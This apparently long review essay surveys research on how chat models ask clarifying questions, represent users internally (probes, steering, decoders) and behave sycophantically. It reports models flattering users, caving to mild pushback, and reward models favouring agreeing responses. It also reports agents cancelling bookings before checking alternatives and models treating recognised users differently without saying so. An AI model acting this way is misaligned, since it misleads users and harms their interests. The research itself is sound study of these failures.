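The ordinary reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single responses. Using it improved Llama 2's questions but had little effect on the other two models' questions, whereas scoring questions by the answers that followed improved all three models' questions. Reward models trained on single turns are therefore bad at identifying which question is useful, whether or not they also undervalue asking.

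Deciding when to ask was harder. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question did so 56% of the time. Its choices matched the annotators' labels of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, barely more than the 52.1% expected if it had asked at random equally often. It was better at recognising when a question was clear and its direct answer would be right (62%, against 55% at random).

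Simulating users probably exaggerates how much questions help. Asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on *unambiguous* questions. The simulated user was a model that already had the expected answer, so its replies could contain useful hints even after the researchers removed those that stated the answer outright. A real user normally knows what they meant but not the answer. The method also barely penalizes asking, since it ranks a question above a direct answer if the question satisfies even one more person, however many others it inconveniences.

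### Paying a model to ask

CollabLLM also judges responses by their consequences, but over longer simulated conversations. Other methods give clarifying questions a separate reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces one such method, CIGAsk, and tests it mainly on questions about financial tables. In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

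During training, the model can question a simulated user up to three times before it answers, and receives a reward for the accuracy of its final answer. CIGAsk adds a reward for how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with the reply in the conversation and again with the reply removed:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^* \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{without reply})$$

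If the reply raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which adds 0.21 to the reward after scaling by 0.3. Asking "Which period are you asking about?" adds more to the reward than "Could you provide more context?", which adds little because the user can only repeat the request.

The other addition depends on whether annotators had labelled the query ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query. It loses 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous query without asking, or if it asks about a clear one. Li and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B with and without each addition.

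| Rewards used in training | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries | Accuracy of final answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Plus information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Plus ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The first row matters most for the argument about reward training. The model was rewarded for the final answer of a whole conversation, which removes the penalty that single-turn scoring puts on questions, but it still asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous queries. It had never asked in tests before reinforcement learning began, so training probably had few successful questions to reinforce. Rewarding whole conversations makes asking worthwhile, but a model may still not learn to ask unless something else leads it to ask during training.

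The ambiguity bonus provides that incentive, but it rewards agreement with a label, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. The full system also asked too often. About 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly three in five of the queries it asked about were clear. On two sets of general-knowledge questions outside its training data, it asked for clarification 6% and 9% of the time.

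*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) instead sets an explicit penalty for each question. In its game, a customer refers to an item in a shop, such as "that jacket", and the model has to identify it from a list of candidates. A correct choice scores 1, a wrong one scores -1, and each of up to three questions subtracts 0.1. With two equally likely jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one question that identifies the right jacket and then choosing it scores 0.9.

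Without training or any description of the game, Qwen2.5 7B asked questions in 52% of the episodes that didn't need them and asked none in 74% of the episodes that did. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the basket. Its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for a policy that never asked. The number of questions it asked would have been a misleading measure of how well it handled uncertainty.

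Training the model to imitate an ideal player then raised its reward to 0.938. The paper's own method, BACE, keeps this imitator frozen. At each turn, the imitator writes both a question and an answer, and a small added network chooses which to use. The network learns this choice from the game's rewards and is given a list of the candidates that earlier replies have not ruled out. BACE earned 0.940. Its advantage was clearest when the ideal player needed three or more questions. In those cases, BACE asked the right number 83% of the time, compared with 67% for the imitator. Two standard reinforcement learning methods that started from the same imitator did slightly worse than the imitator itself. In one run of one method, the model ended up answering after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed more.

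BACE's decisions almost always followed the simple rule of asking while more than one candidate remained. That rule works well in this game because the penalty for asking is small and the penalty for a mistake is large. Khebour and Krishnaswamy did not vary either penalty, so their result does not show that BACE would ask less if the penalty for asking were larger. The list of candidates also made it clear when no question was needed, since it then contained only one item. Training can clearly teach a small model when to ask if the possible goals are few and already listed, but an ordinary chat model has to think of the possible goals itself.

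### Agents that can stop before they act

Guessing is riskier when a model can send emails, delete files or change bookings. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to cancel a flight and take a window seat on the next one. Some models cancelled the booking before finding that there was no suitable seat.

The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as missing information or a contradiction. A pair counts only if the agent gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

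Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, succeeding on 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 59.4%. The best score was 69% when the request lacked necessary information and 53% when it could refer to more than one action. On average, the models carried out 81% of the tasks they should have, but held back on only 59% of the others. Refusing counts as much as asking, so these figures measure general caution, not just asking.

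The benchmark also gives some indication of whether agents consider how serious a mistake would be. On tasks where they should have held back, they refused or asked 63% of the time when acting would have changed something, such as a file or a booking, and 62% of the time when the user only wanted information. An ideal agent would always hold back on these tasks, but an imperfect one that considered consequences should at least hold back more often when mistakes are harder to undo. These models held back about equally often in both cases. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that coding agents mostly guessed when given incomplete instructions for managing software systems.

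Data from ordinary use are more favourable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Of the times it stopped, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests.

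Anthropic interprets the increase as a sign that Claude is partly aware of its own uncertainty, but notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also involve more decisions to ask about, and the figures do not measure whether the answers changed what Claude did. Anthropic trains Claude specifically to ask about ambiguous tasks, so the increase is not evidence that ordinary reward training makes models ask. In separate data on agents that customers built with Claude, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which suggests that many wrong guesses can be corrected.

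How often an agent asks questions also depends on its harness, the software that manages the model's tools and the text it receives. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses each. They gave the agents complete instructions for 48 tasks, then versions in which the goal, the background information or the rules were vague or missing. How often the agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models.

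Agents had particular difficulty resolving unclear rules by asking. Unclear rules lowered the share of tasks that agents finished by only 2 percentage points, but lowered the share in which they followed the intended rules by 73 points. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, so they estimated the benefit of a reply by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked with that agent's average result under complete instructions. By this estimate, replies would let agents finish many of the tasks they had left unfinished, but would prevent few of the broken rules. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule if it can finish the task without seeing any sign that the rule exists.

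*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests newer models that operate a computer for simulated users, who sometimes don't state everything they need. Most omissions occurred in tasks where the user wanted information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model in more than 5%. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions. Only 24% of these were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about requirements the user had already stated and the rest were irrelevant. When attempts at the same task were compared, four models got better results in those where they asked a question, and five got worse results.

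On tasks that required an action, the agents asked a question in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. Most of the questions in the first case were requests for confirmation. The agents therefore adapted to what users said about being consulted, which a model can do without estimating how useful the answer would be.

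## What probes show about internal models of the user

A chat model's activations may contain more information about the user than its responses reflect. For example, one of the models fine-tuned to recommend flights had information about users' preferences that it hardly used. A chat model's *user model* is whatever it represents internally about the person it is talking to. A user model supports preference inference only if it contains information beyond the words of the conversation, affects the response, and covers what the user wants as well as who they are. Most research has examined the first two conditions, mostly for attributes such as age and gender.

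### Reading attributes from activations

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe turns such a list into a probability. For a user's gender, the formula is

$$P(\text{female} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ gives each one a weight and $b$ is a constant. Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ to fit conversations in which they know the user's gender, then test the probe on other conversations. The chat model's own weights stay the same.

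Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes of this kind on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a 2023 model. Real conversations rarely come with reliable labels, so the team had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The team trained reading probes on the activations after an added prompt about the user, and control probes on the activations at the end of the user's own message. They used the control probes for steering.

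The reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, which looks like strong evidence of a user model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, then tested how well a classifier could predict the same attributes from the text alone (a wording baseline). The classifier counts words, word pairs and fragments of two to four characters. It contains no language model and does not use Llama's activations.

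| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 33% |

Every reading probe is within the baseline's margin of error, and every control probe is slightly below the baseline. The classifier did about as well when it saw only the user's messages, so the cues were in what the simulated users wrote. Some of these cues were probably habits of the model playing the user. When Garg took the classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, depending on the attribute.

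A network computes its activations from the text, so they usually preserve whatever makes the text easy to classify. A probe could identify most teenagers and pensioners from words such as "homework" and "retirement", even if the network never combined those words into an estimate of age. If the network did estimate the user's age, a probe would score about the same, because the baseline is already close to the maximum. Chen and colleagues' accuracies therefore don't establish that Llama has a user model, and Garg's result doesn't show that it lacks one.

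Probes are more informative when wording alone does not predict the answer. Garg also re-examined published probes for whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons of numbers, these probes classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy. The accuracy of a wording classifier trained on the same comparisons was 49%, no better than guessing.

For user attributes, the nearest equivalents are tests on real people. The 2024 probes were right about real users 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. A follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports that a gender probe trained on synthetic conversations correctly classified 89.5% of Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender. The habits of a role-playing model can't explain that score, but differences in the words men and women use on Reddit might. Measuring how much the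 activations add would require a baseline that predicts gender from the wording of the same comments alone.

A different control checks whether a probe responds to the user's attributes or just to striking words. In a talk, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), two of Chen's co-authors, described giving the socioeconomic probe sentences such as "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", with brands ranging from Kia upwards. A probe that only detected expensive brands would give similar readings for both sentences. They took the results as evidence that the probe captures the user's attributes. The comparison counts against the probe detecting only brand names, but it could still be responding to the difference in wording between "I have" and "his friend has".

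Probes can also show how a model's estimate of the user changes with new evidence. *What gives you away: how LLMs form opinions of you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicated Chen and colleagues' probes on another model. For a neutral message, the probe gave a 0.94 probability that the user was male. Adding "dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and adding "mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. In log odds, the two phrases moved the estimate by the same amount, 2.75, in opposite directions. Equally strong evidence should shift the log odds equally under Bayes' rule, but the starting estimate was badly skewed towards male, and the evidence counted for too little, since a user who mentions being a mum of three is almost certainly a woman.

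Probe readings can also reverse when the user changes. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* used age probes on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and switched users partway through a conversation. The reading changed at once if the new user stated their age, and within one or two turns otherwise. The model seldom acknowledged the change or acted on it, so the updated reading may have made little difference to users.

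### Editing the user model

Steering tests whether a representation matters by changing it while the text stays the same. In the simplest form, a researcher adds a chosen direction $d$ to the activations as the model writes its response:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For a linear probe, $d$ can be the probe's weight vector, since moving $h$ in that direction changes the probe's output fastest. If the response then changes, the wording of the conversation can't be the reason.

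Chen and colleagues' follow-up applied such edits to 120 requests in several open models. Editing the user model affected the responses in the same way as stating the user's attributes in the conversation. Gradually raising the represented socioeconomic status gradually raised the prices of the items the model suggested.

In one of Viégas and Wattenberg's examples, editing the model's representation of the user's status changed the facts the chatbot gave. A user in Boston asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. With the status set to "middle", the chatbot mentioned direct and connecting flights. With it set to "low", the chatbot said there were no direct flights. The user had said nothing about money, and although suggesting cheaper options would have been a reasonable response to a tight budget, a user's budget has no bearing on which flights exist.

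Removing a direction tests whether the model depends on it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote matched pairs of conversations in which only one version contained hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of playground games. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. In five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, hints that the user was a child or was Black changed the recommendations every time, while hints that the user was white never changed them.

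Yan and colleagues subtracted the activations for the neutral version from those for the version with hints. In general, the larger this difference was, the more the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. That alone is weak evidence, because a stronger hint could separately produce both a larger internal difference and a larger change in the films. The team therefore removed the average difference while the model was responding. If $d$ is a direction of length one, the edit is

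$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

This removes only the part of $h$ that lies along $d$. In the three models on which the team tried it, removal could suppress the effect of the hints, often more effectively than an instruction to ignore demographics. That instruction sometimes made the stereotyping worse. Removing one attribute's influence while leaving another's intact worked only for some models and attributes.

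When a conversation contained hints about two attributes, the internal difference was roughly the sum of the differences for each attribute alone, but the change in the recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate changes. A list of five films may have too little room to reflect both attributes. Still, the model could be accumulating evidence internally that its output only partly shows.

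### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, started from what a model itself infers, rather than from cues chosen by researchers as in these experiments. They collected about 58,000 conversations and prompts from two public datasets and asked each model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. A model's answer is a set of probabilities, such as 80% male and 20% female. These are its beliefs about the user, and they may be wrong.

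The method then uses two frozen copies of the model. The first, called the teacher, reads the conversation. The second, the student, sees only a question about the user. A *read map* $A$ compresses one layer of the teacher's activations, $h_T$, from 4,096 numbers to 128:

$$v = A h_T$$

A *write map* $B$ expands these 128 numbers again and adds them to the student's activations, $h_S$:

$$\tilde{h}_S = h_S + Bv$$

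Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. It minimises the average, over conversations $c$ and attributes $a$, of

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(b_a(c)\,\|\,\hat b_a(c)\big) = \sum_i b_{a,i}(c)\,\log\frac{b_{a,i}(c)}{\hat b_{a,i}(c)}$$

where $b_a(c)$ contains the model's answer probabilities when it has read the conversation and $\hat b_a(c)$ contains the student's. The loss is zero when the two match. If the model gives 80% and 20% and the student gives 60% and 40%, it is about 0.09. The student has never seen the conversation, so it can match the answers only if the 128 numbers carry the information on which they depend.

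Probes on these 128 numbers recovered the model's beliefs almost as well as probes on the full activations. To edit a belief about gender, for example, Holmov and colleagues subtracted the average $v$ for users the model represented as male from the average for those it represented as female, then added the difference through the write map. They compared this with ordinary steering, which used the same kind of difference in the full activations, and with a control that used random vectors of the same size. The table gives the share of the model's answers about the user that each edit flipped.

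| Model | Belief Self-Distillation | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The direction of the edit matters, because random vectors flipped far fewer answers. In Llama, the trained write map also beat a random one in 85 of 86 comparisons. But the comparison with ordinary steering gives the new method an advantage, because its write map was trained to produce answers to this kind of question. Flipping a multiple-choice answer about the user is also different from changing how the model helps with a task such as writing a letter. Holmov and colleagues give individual examples of changed help, such as a different film recommendation. They found that changing a model's belief about the user's intent can affect whether it refuses a request.

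The edits were only partly selective. Steering one attribute in Llama also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since income is evidence about education. But if an edit to "income" changes a travel recommendation, the cause may be something else that the edit altered.

Holmov and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on prompts that began with a declaration, such as "I don't have much money." They measured accuracy with a score that averages over all possible answers to a question, so common answers don't dominate. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.34. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new prompts with declarations, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that kind of conversation.

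A probe that has learned to detect declarations is of little use when users don't make any. This weakens conclusions about ordinary users from any experiment that relies on planted cues. It does not quite contradict the result with Reddit comments, which concerned only gender and used probes trained on whole conversations. For natural conversations, the researchers compared the scores with those of probes on random vectors rather than with a wording baseline, so they did not rule out that the text alone could predict many of the model's beliefs.

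### Decoders that answer questions

A linear probe needs labelled examples for each attribute. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2025) trained a decoder that can answer plain-language questions about any attribute. The decoder is a second copy of the chat model that receives activations in place of text, along with a question such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user.

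The right answer for this purpose is the model's *revealed belief*, the attribute that its responses imply. For example, a user might mention eating kimchi stew every morning and ask for an invented Wikipedia biography of themselves. If the biography gives their country as South Korea, the model's revealed belief is that the user is from South Korea. To train the decoder, Choi and colleagues hid facts about the user in the system prompt (instructions that the user doesn't see) and kept the examples in which the model's response reflected them. The decoder received activations only from the user's message, so it couldn't read the facts directly from the system prompt.

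The researchers tested the decoder on real conversations from PRISM. For Llama-3.1-8B, it matched users' stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, which suggests it was picking up the model's inferences, including mistaken ones. Direct questions worked much worse on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. An open question got the user's gender right 26% of the time and a multiple-choice question 6%, compared with 47% for the decoder. A model's statements about its user can therefore be a poor guide to its activations, at least on a topic as sensitive as gender.

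Since the decoder is a language model, it might recover the word "kimchi" from the activations and infer the country on its own. It would then seem to find a user model even if the chat model had none. Choi and colleagues' study of individual neurons provides the best evidence against this. They traced which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B most influenced the country in the biography, and selected 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then amplified the France neurons while the model processed a message about something else, such as Korean food. The model became more likely to write "France", and the decoder's answers shifted the same way, although it had not been trained on activations edited like this. A decoder that only recovered the user's words should have given the same answer as before, because the message had not changed.

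This result is finer-grained than steering with one large vector because it links a belief about the user to a few identified neurons. But the task is to fill in a missing country in a biography, which doesn't require inferring what a user wants.

Choi and colleagues also found that a decoder can read a belief accurately without giving researchers a way to change it. They compared a decoder that received one middle layer with one that received every layer, and the two read attributes about equally well. But when the researchers adjusted the activations until the decoder gave a new answer, the chat model's behaviour changed much more when the decoder received every layer. An accurate decoder may therefore be reading a copy of the information that the model doesn't use.

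Other tools make fewer assumptions about what to look for. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), also from Transluce, trains an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, so researchers don't have to design and test each hypothesis by hand. Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders turn an activation into a written description, then try to rebuild the activation from that description. The description could include a goal that researchers had not thought to look for. But good reconstruction alone would not show that the model had inferred the goal, because a summary of the user's message might work just as well.

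### Who the user is and what the user wants

Choi and colleagues also expect RLHF to make chat models form internal models of the user. Their experiments don't test whether RLHF is the cause, which would require a comparison with models that have had no reward training. If the argument is right, chat models should represent whatever affects raters' choices. That could include the user's goal, but also the user's age, nationality and wish for praise.

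Most of the attributes in this research are demographic. Sometimes the right answer depends on them. A child who asks for five films should get different ones from an adult, and someone in Japan who asks where to renew a driving licence needs a Japanese office. In other cases the attribute is only a weak clue to what the user wants. Yan and colleagues measured whether films matched a stereotype of the user's group, but their simulated users had no recorded tastes, so the experiment can't show whether the changed recommendations suited anyone better.

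A few studies come closer to measuring users' goals. Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes include whether the user's intent is benign, what kind of evidence the user prefers, and whether the user is seeking the truth, confirmation of a belief or help in persuading someone. These attributes are still coarse, since two people may both want the truth about a report's finances, but one in a paragraph and the other in a table. The model's representation may be even coarser, because the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and a conversational style were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means identical). The apparent estimate of intent may largely be a general impression of whether the user is friendly.

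In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to score, from 0 to 1, nine assumptions about what the user was looking for, including information, practical help, emotional support and validation. They then trained probes to predict these scores from activations. These assumptions concern the purpose of a conversation much more directly than age or gender does. For example, two users may describe the same quarrel with a friend when one wants comfort and the other wants advice.

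The models' guesses about the user were only moderately good. For 90 prompts, people chose the most plausible of three descriptions of the user, which a model had ranked first, fifth and tenth. They picked the description the model ranked first more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Steering with Cheng and colleagues' probes changed how readily a model affirmed the user, which suggests that something related to the model's assumptions about the user affects its responses. Most results went in the expected direction, but strengthening the assumption that the user wants objectivity made the model more affirming. A probe can predict the score that a model gives for "wants objectivity" while its direction does something else in the network, so researchers can't infer a direction's meaning from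 its label.

The flight-recommendation game still provides the most direct probes for users' preferences, but steering worked well there only after training on an ideal assistant's recommendations.

A model can also learn about a user by recognising who they are. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, August 2026) tested 24 models with 280 identities. The models behaved differently towards people they recognised but rarely mentioned this in their reasoning.

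Such a change can help the user. A well-known statistician who asks what a p-value is may want a technical answer. But if the statistician and a stranger both ask for a paragraph that a 12-year-old can understand, treating them differently would fail the test of goal tracking. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention its assumption about the user, the user doesn't learn of it, so the different treatment is harder to correct.

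### An experiment that would probe for goals

To find a representation of a goal, researchers would need conversations in which they know the user's goal but the wording doesn't reveal it. In the report-shortening example, each participant would choose or be assigned a goal before the conversation, either a one-page summary or tighter wording with nothing cut. The participant would then talk to the model without stating the goal outright. Managers, lawyers and students should each pursue the two goals equally often, so that a probe can't succeed by identifying the user's job.

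Some conversations should use the same words to imply different goals:

- "The lawyers approved it yesterday and the board will read it tomorrow" suggests a summary.
- "The board approved it yesterday and the lawyers will read it tomorrow" suggests keeping every clause.

A classifier that counts word pairs can still learn that "board will" goes with summaries. The test set should therefore use other readers, such as a minister and a team of auditors, and other kinds of evidence, such as a page limit or a complaint about an earlier draft. The researchers have to train the wording baseline on the same conversations as the probe and evaluate it on the same test set. If the baseline scores far above 50%, they need to rewrite the conversations before drawing any conclusion from the probe.

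Garg's method of scaling gives a way to report the result. Suppose the wording baseline is right 55% of the time and the probe 83%. Suppose also that an ideal observer, who knows how often users with each goal make each remark, is right 90% of the time, because some conversations remain ambiguous. The share of the available improvement that the probe captures is

$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ideal} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{0.83 - 0.55}{0.90 - 0.55} = 0.8$$

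The probe's reading should also match the posterior calculated earlier after each of the user's two remarks, the first about the board's two minutes and the second about the tables. A reading that jumped to nearly 1 after the first remark and stayed there would indicate that the model was responding to a cue rather than updating an estimate.

Steering would then test whether the model uses the estimate. The researchers would keep the conversation unchanged, push the activations towards one goal, and have judges who don't know about the edit classify the responses. If the remark about the board raises the share of summaries from 60% to 92%, an edit that changes the probe's output by the same amount should have a similar effect. Removing the direction after the user has made the remark should bring the share back towards 60%. Adding random vectors of the same size, or a direction for the user's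 job, should change the share much less.

The hardest alternative to exclude is a direction that only means "write less". Editing along it would turn a tightened report into a summary, even though the direction represents nothing about the user. Asking whether the definitions belong in the main text or an appendix can separate the two explanations. A user preparing for the board probably needs them in an appendix, while one preparing for the lawyers needs them in the text. Both answers are a few words long, so a direction for brevity should not favour either. Editing the represented goal should change this answer but not the response to a request to check the spelling.

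The same set-up could test whether the model acts on its uncertainty about the goal. If it does, an edit that moves the probe's reading from 0.92 to 0.50 should make a clarifying question more likely, and the reverse edit should make one less likely. If the edits change which version the model writes but not how often it asks a clarifying question, the model uses its best guess about the goal but not its uncertainty.

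## Sycophancy and the difference between a user's goal and a user's approval

Sycophancy means telling users what they will approve of instead of what is accurate or serves their goals. A model that praises a poem more warmly because the user wrote it has responded to a cue about that user, so sycophancy is some evidence that chat models extract information about users from a conversation, though it is less clear what information they extract.

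### Goal, opinion and rating

Suppose an author uploads the first chapter of a novel and asks for blunt criticism. They say that it took six years, that they think it is their best work, and that a literary agent will read it on Friday. The chapter is well written but very slow. A model could be tracking any of three things.

| What the model tracks | What it is here | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
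| The user's goal | A chapter that will impress the agent | Explains that the chapter is too slow and marks what to cut |
| The user's opinion | The chapter is excellent | Agrees that it is excellent |
| The reaction that would earn a high rating | The author feels taken seriously and is still proud | Bluntly criticises two commas and praises the rest |

The last row depends on who gives the rating. An author rating with a thumbs-up button may reward the remark about the commas, while a paid rater who has read the request for bluntness and has no stake in the chapter may prefer the advice to cut it.

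Praise alone doesn't show whether a model is tracking the user's goal or the user's approval. The model may no longer be following a request for bluntness made many messages earlier, as often happens with stated preferences. It may also praise every chapter it receives, in which case it has inferred nothing about this author. The informative tests keep the work or the question the same and change what the user reveals.

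### Answers that follow the user's views

Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced an early test of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). An invented user describes who they are and what they believe, then asks a multiple-choice question. Models trained with RLHF to be helpful tended to choose the answer that fit the user's self-description. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023), which built on these tests, lists three sets of questions, on politics, philosophy and research into language processing. The political set combines 17 topics with 58 identities.

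A user who asks for the model's view gains little from hearing their own view repeated, so these results are evidence against goal tracking. The results don't separate the effect of the user's opinion from the effect of the user's identity, because each biography includes both. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) treats the two as separate cues.

In one test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), five deployed assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, commented on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. Their comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. Someone who asks for comments on an argument usually wants to know how good it is, so comments that follow the user's opinion are less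 useful.

In another task, the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants could all name the right poet when asked, but they often wrote the analysis as if the user were correct.

The assistants also gave way under mild pressure. When the user responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In a separate test, users suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, which lowered Llama 2's accuracy by as much as 27%.

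### When a user's view is evidence

Some of this deference could be reasonable, since people tend to object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An objection is six times as likely if the answer is wrong, so it lowers the odds that the answer is right from 9:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. The model should become less confident and check its work, but it should not switch answers. If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, an objection should not affect the model's confidence.

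*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates reasonable updating from sycophancy by comparing how models respond to the same opinion from the user and from someone else. Models estimated the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end or whether people in a given country would find an action acceptable. The prompt contained either no opinion, the opinion of a named third person, or the same opinion introduced by "I believe". A model that treats opinions only as evidence should respond about equally to the last two, so any extra movement towards the user's opinion is a sign of sycophancy.

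The table gives the average shifts in log odds. A shift of 0.32 would raise a 50% probability to 58%, and a shift of 0.62 would raise it to 65%.

| Model | Shift when a third person holds the opinion | Extra shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
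| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every model shifted further toward an opinion when it was the user's than when it was a stranger's, but the share of the shift that depended on its being the user's varied greatly. The two small Llama models shifted only when the opinion was the user's. For GPT-4o mini, about four fifths of the total shift also appeared when the opinion was a stranger's. A test that compared the user's opinion only with no opinion would have counted that four fifths as sycophancy.

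The comparison assumes that the user and the stranger are equally well informed. This is plausible for questions about another country's customs, but not for questions about the user's own job or health, where it may be right to give the user's view extra weight. The comparison may also miss some sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues point out that a user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it, so some of the shift in the first column could also be sycophancy.

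Another check compared the models' answers with Bayes' rule, using each model's own estimates of how likely the outcome was to begin with and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. The check therefore works even for moral questions with no agreed answer. Adding the user's opinion increased a model's error when the model had overreacted to the evidence, but usually reduced it when the model had underreacted, because the opinion pushed it in the right direction for the wrong reason. A sycophantic model can therefore look *more* rational on some questions. The ideal answer in this check ignores the user's opinion, though, so the check would also count a sensible response to a well-informed user as an error.

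Training can reduce the extra weight a model gives to the user's opinion. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates, with the same target whether the prompt contained no opinion, a stranger's opinion or the user's. The extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model had mainly learned to treat the two alike. Its estimates still shifted substantially in response to opinions given without any argument.

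### What raters and reward models favour

Sharma and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in the data used to train reward models. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a weight for each feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices. Raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

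The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote persuasive responses that agreed with them. The reward model from Claude 2's training scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

Human raters also chose the truthful response less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. A response that agreed with a misconception wasn't flattering them, so when they chose it, they probably found it convincing. Some of the reward for sycophancy therefore comes from raters who can't spot an error, and paying them to penalize flattery more wouldn't remove it.

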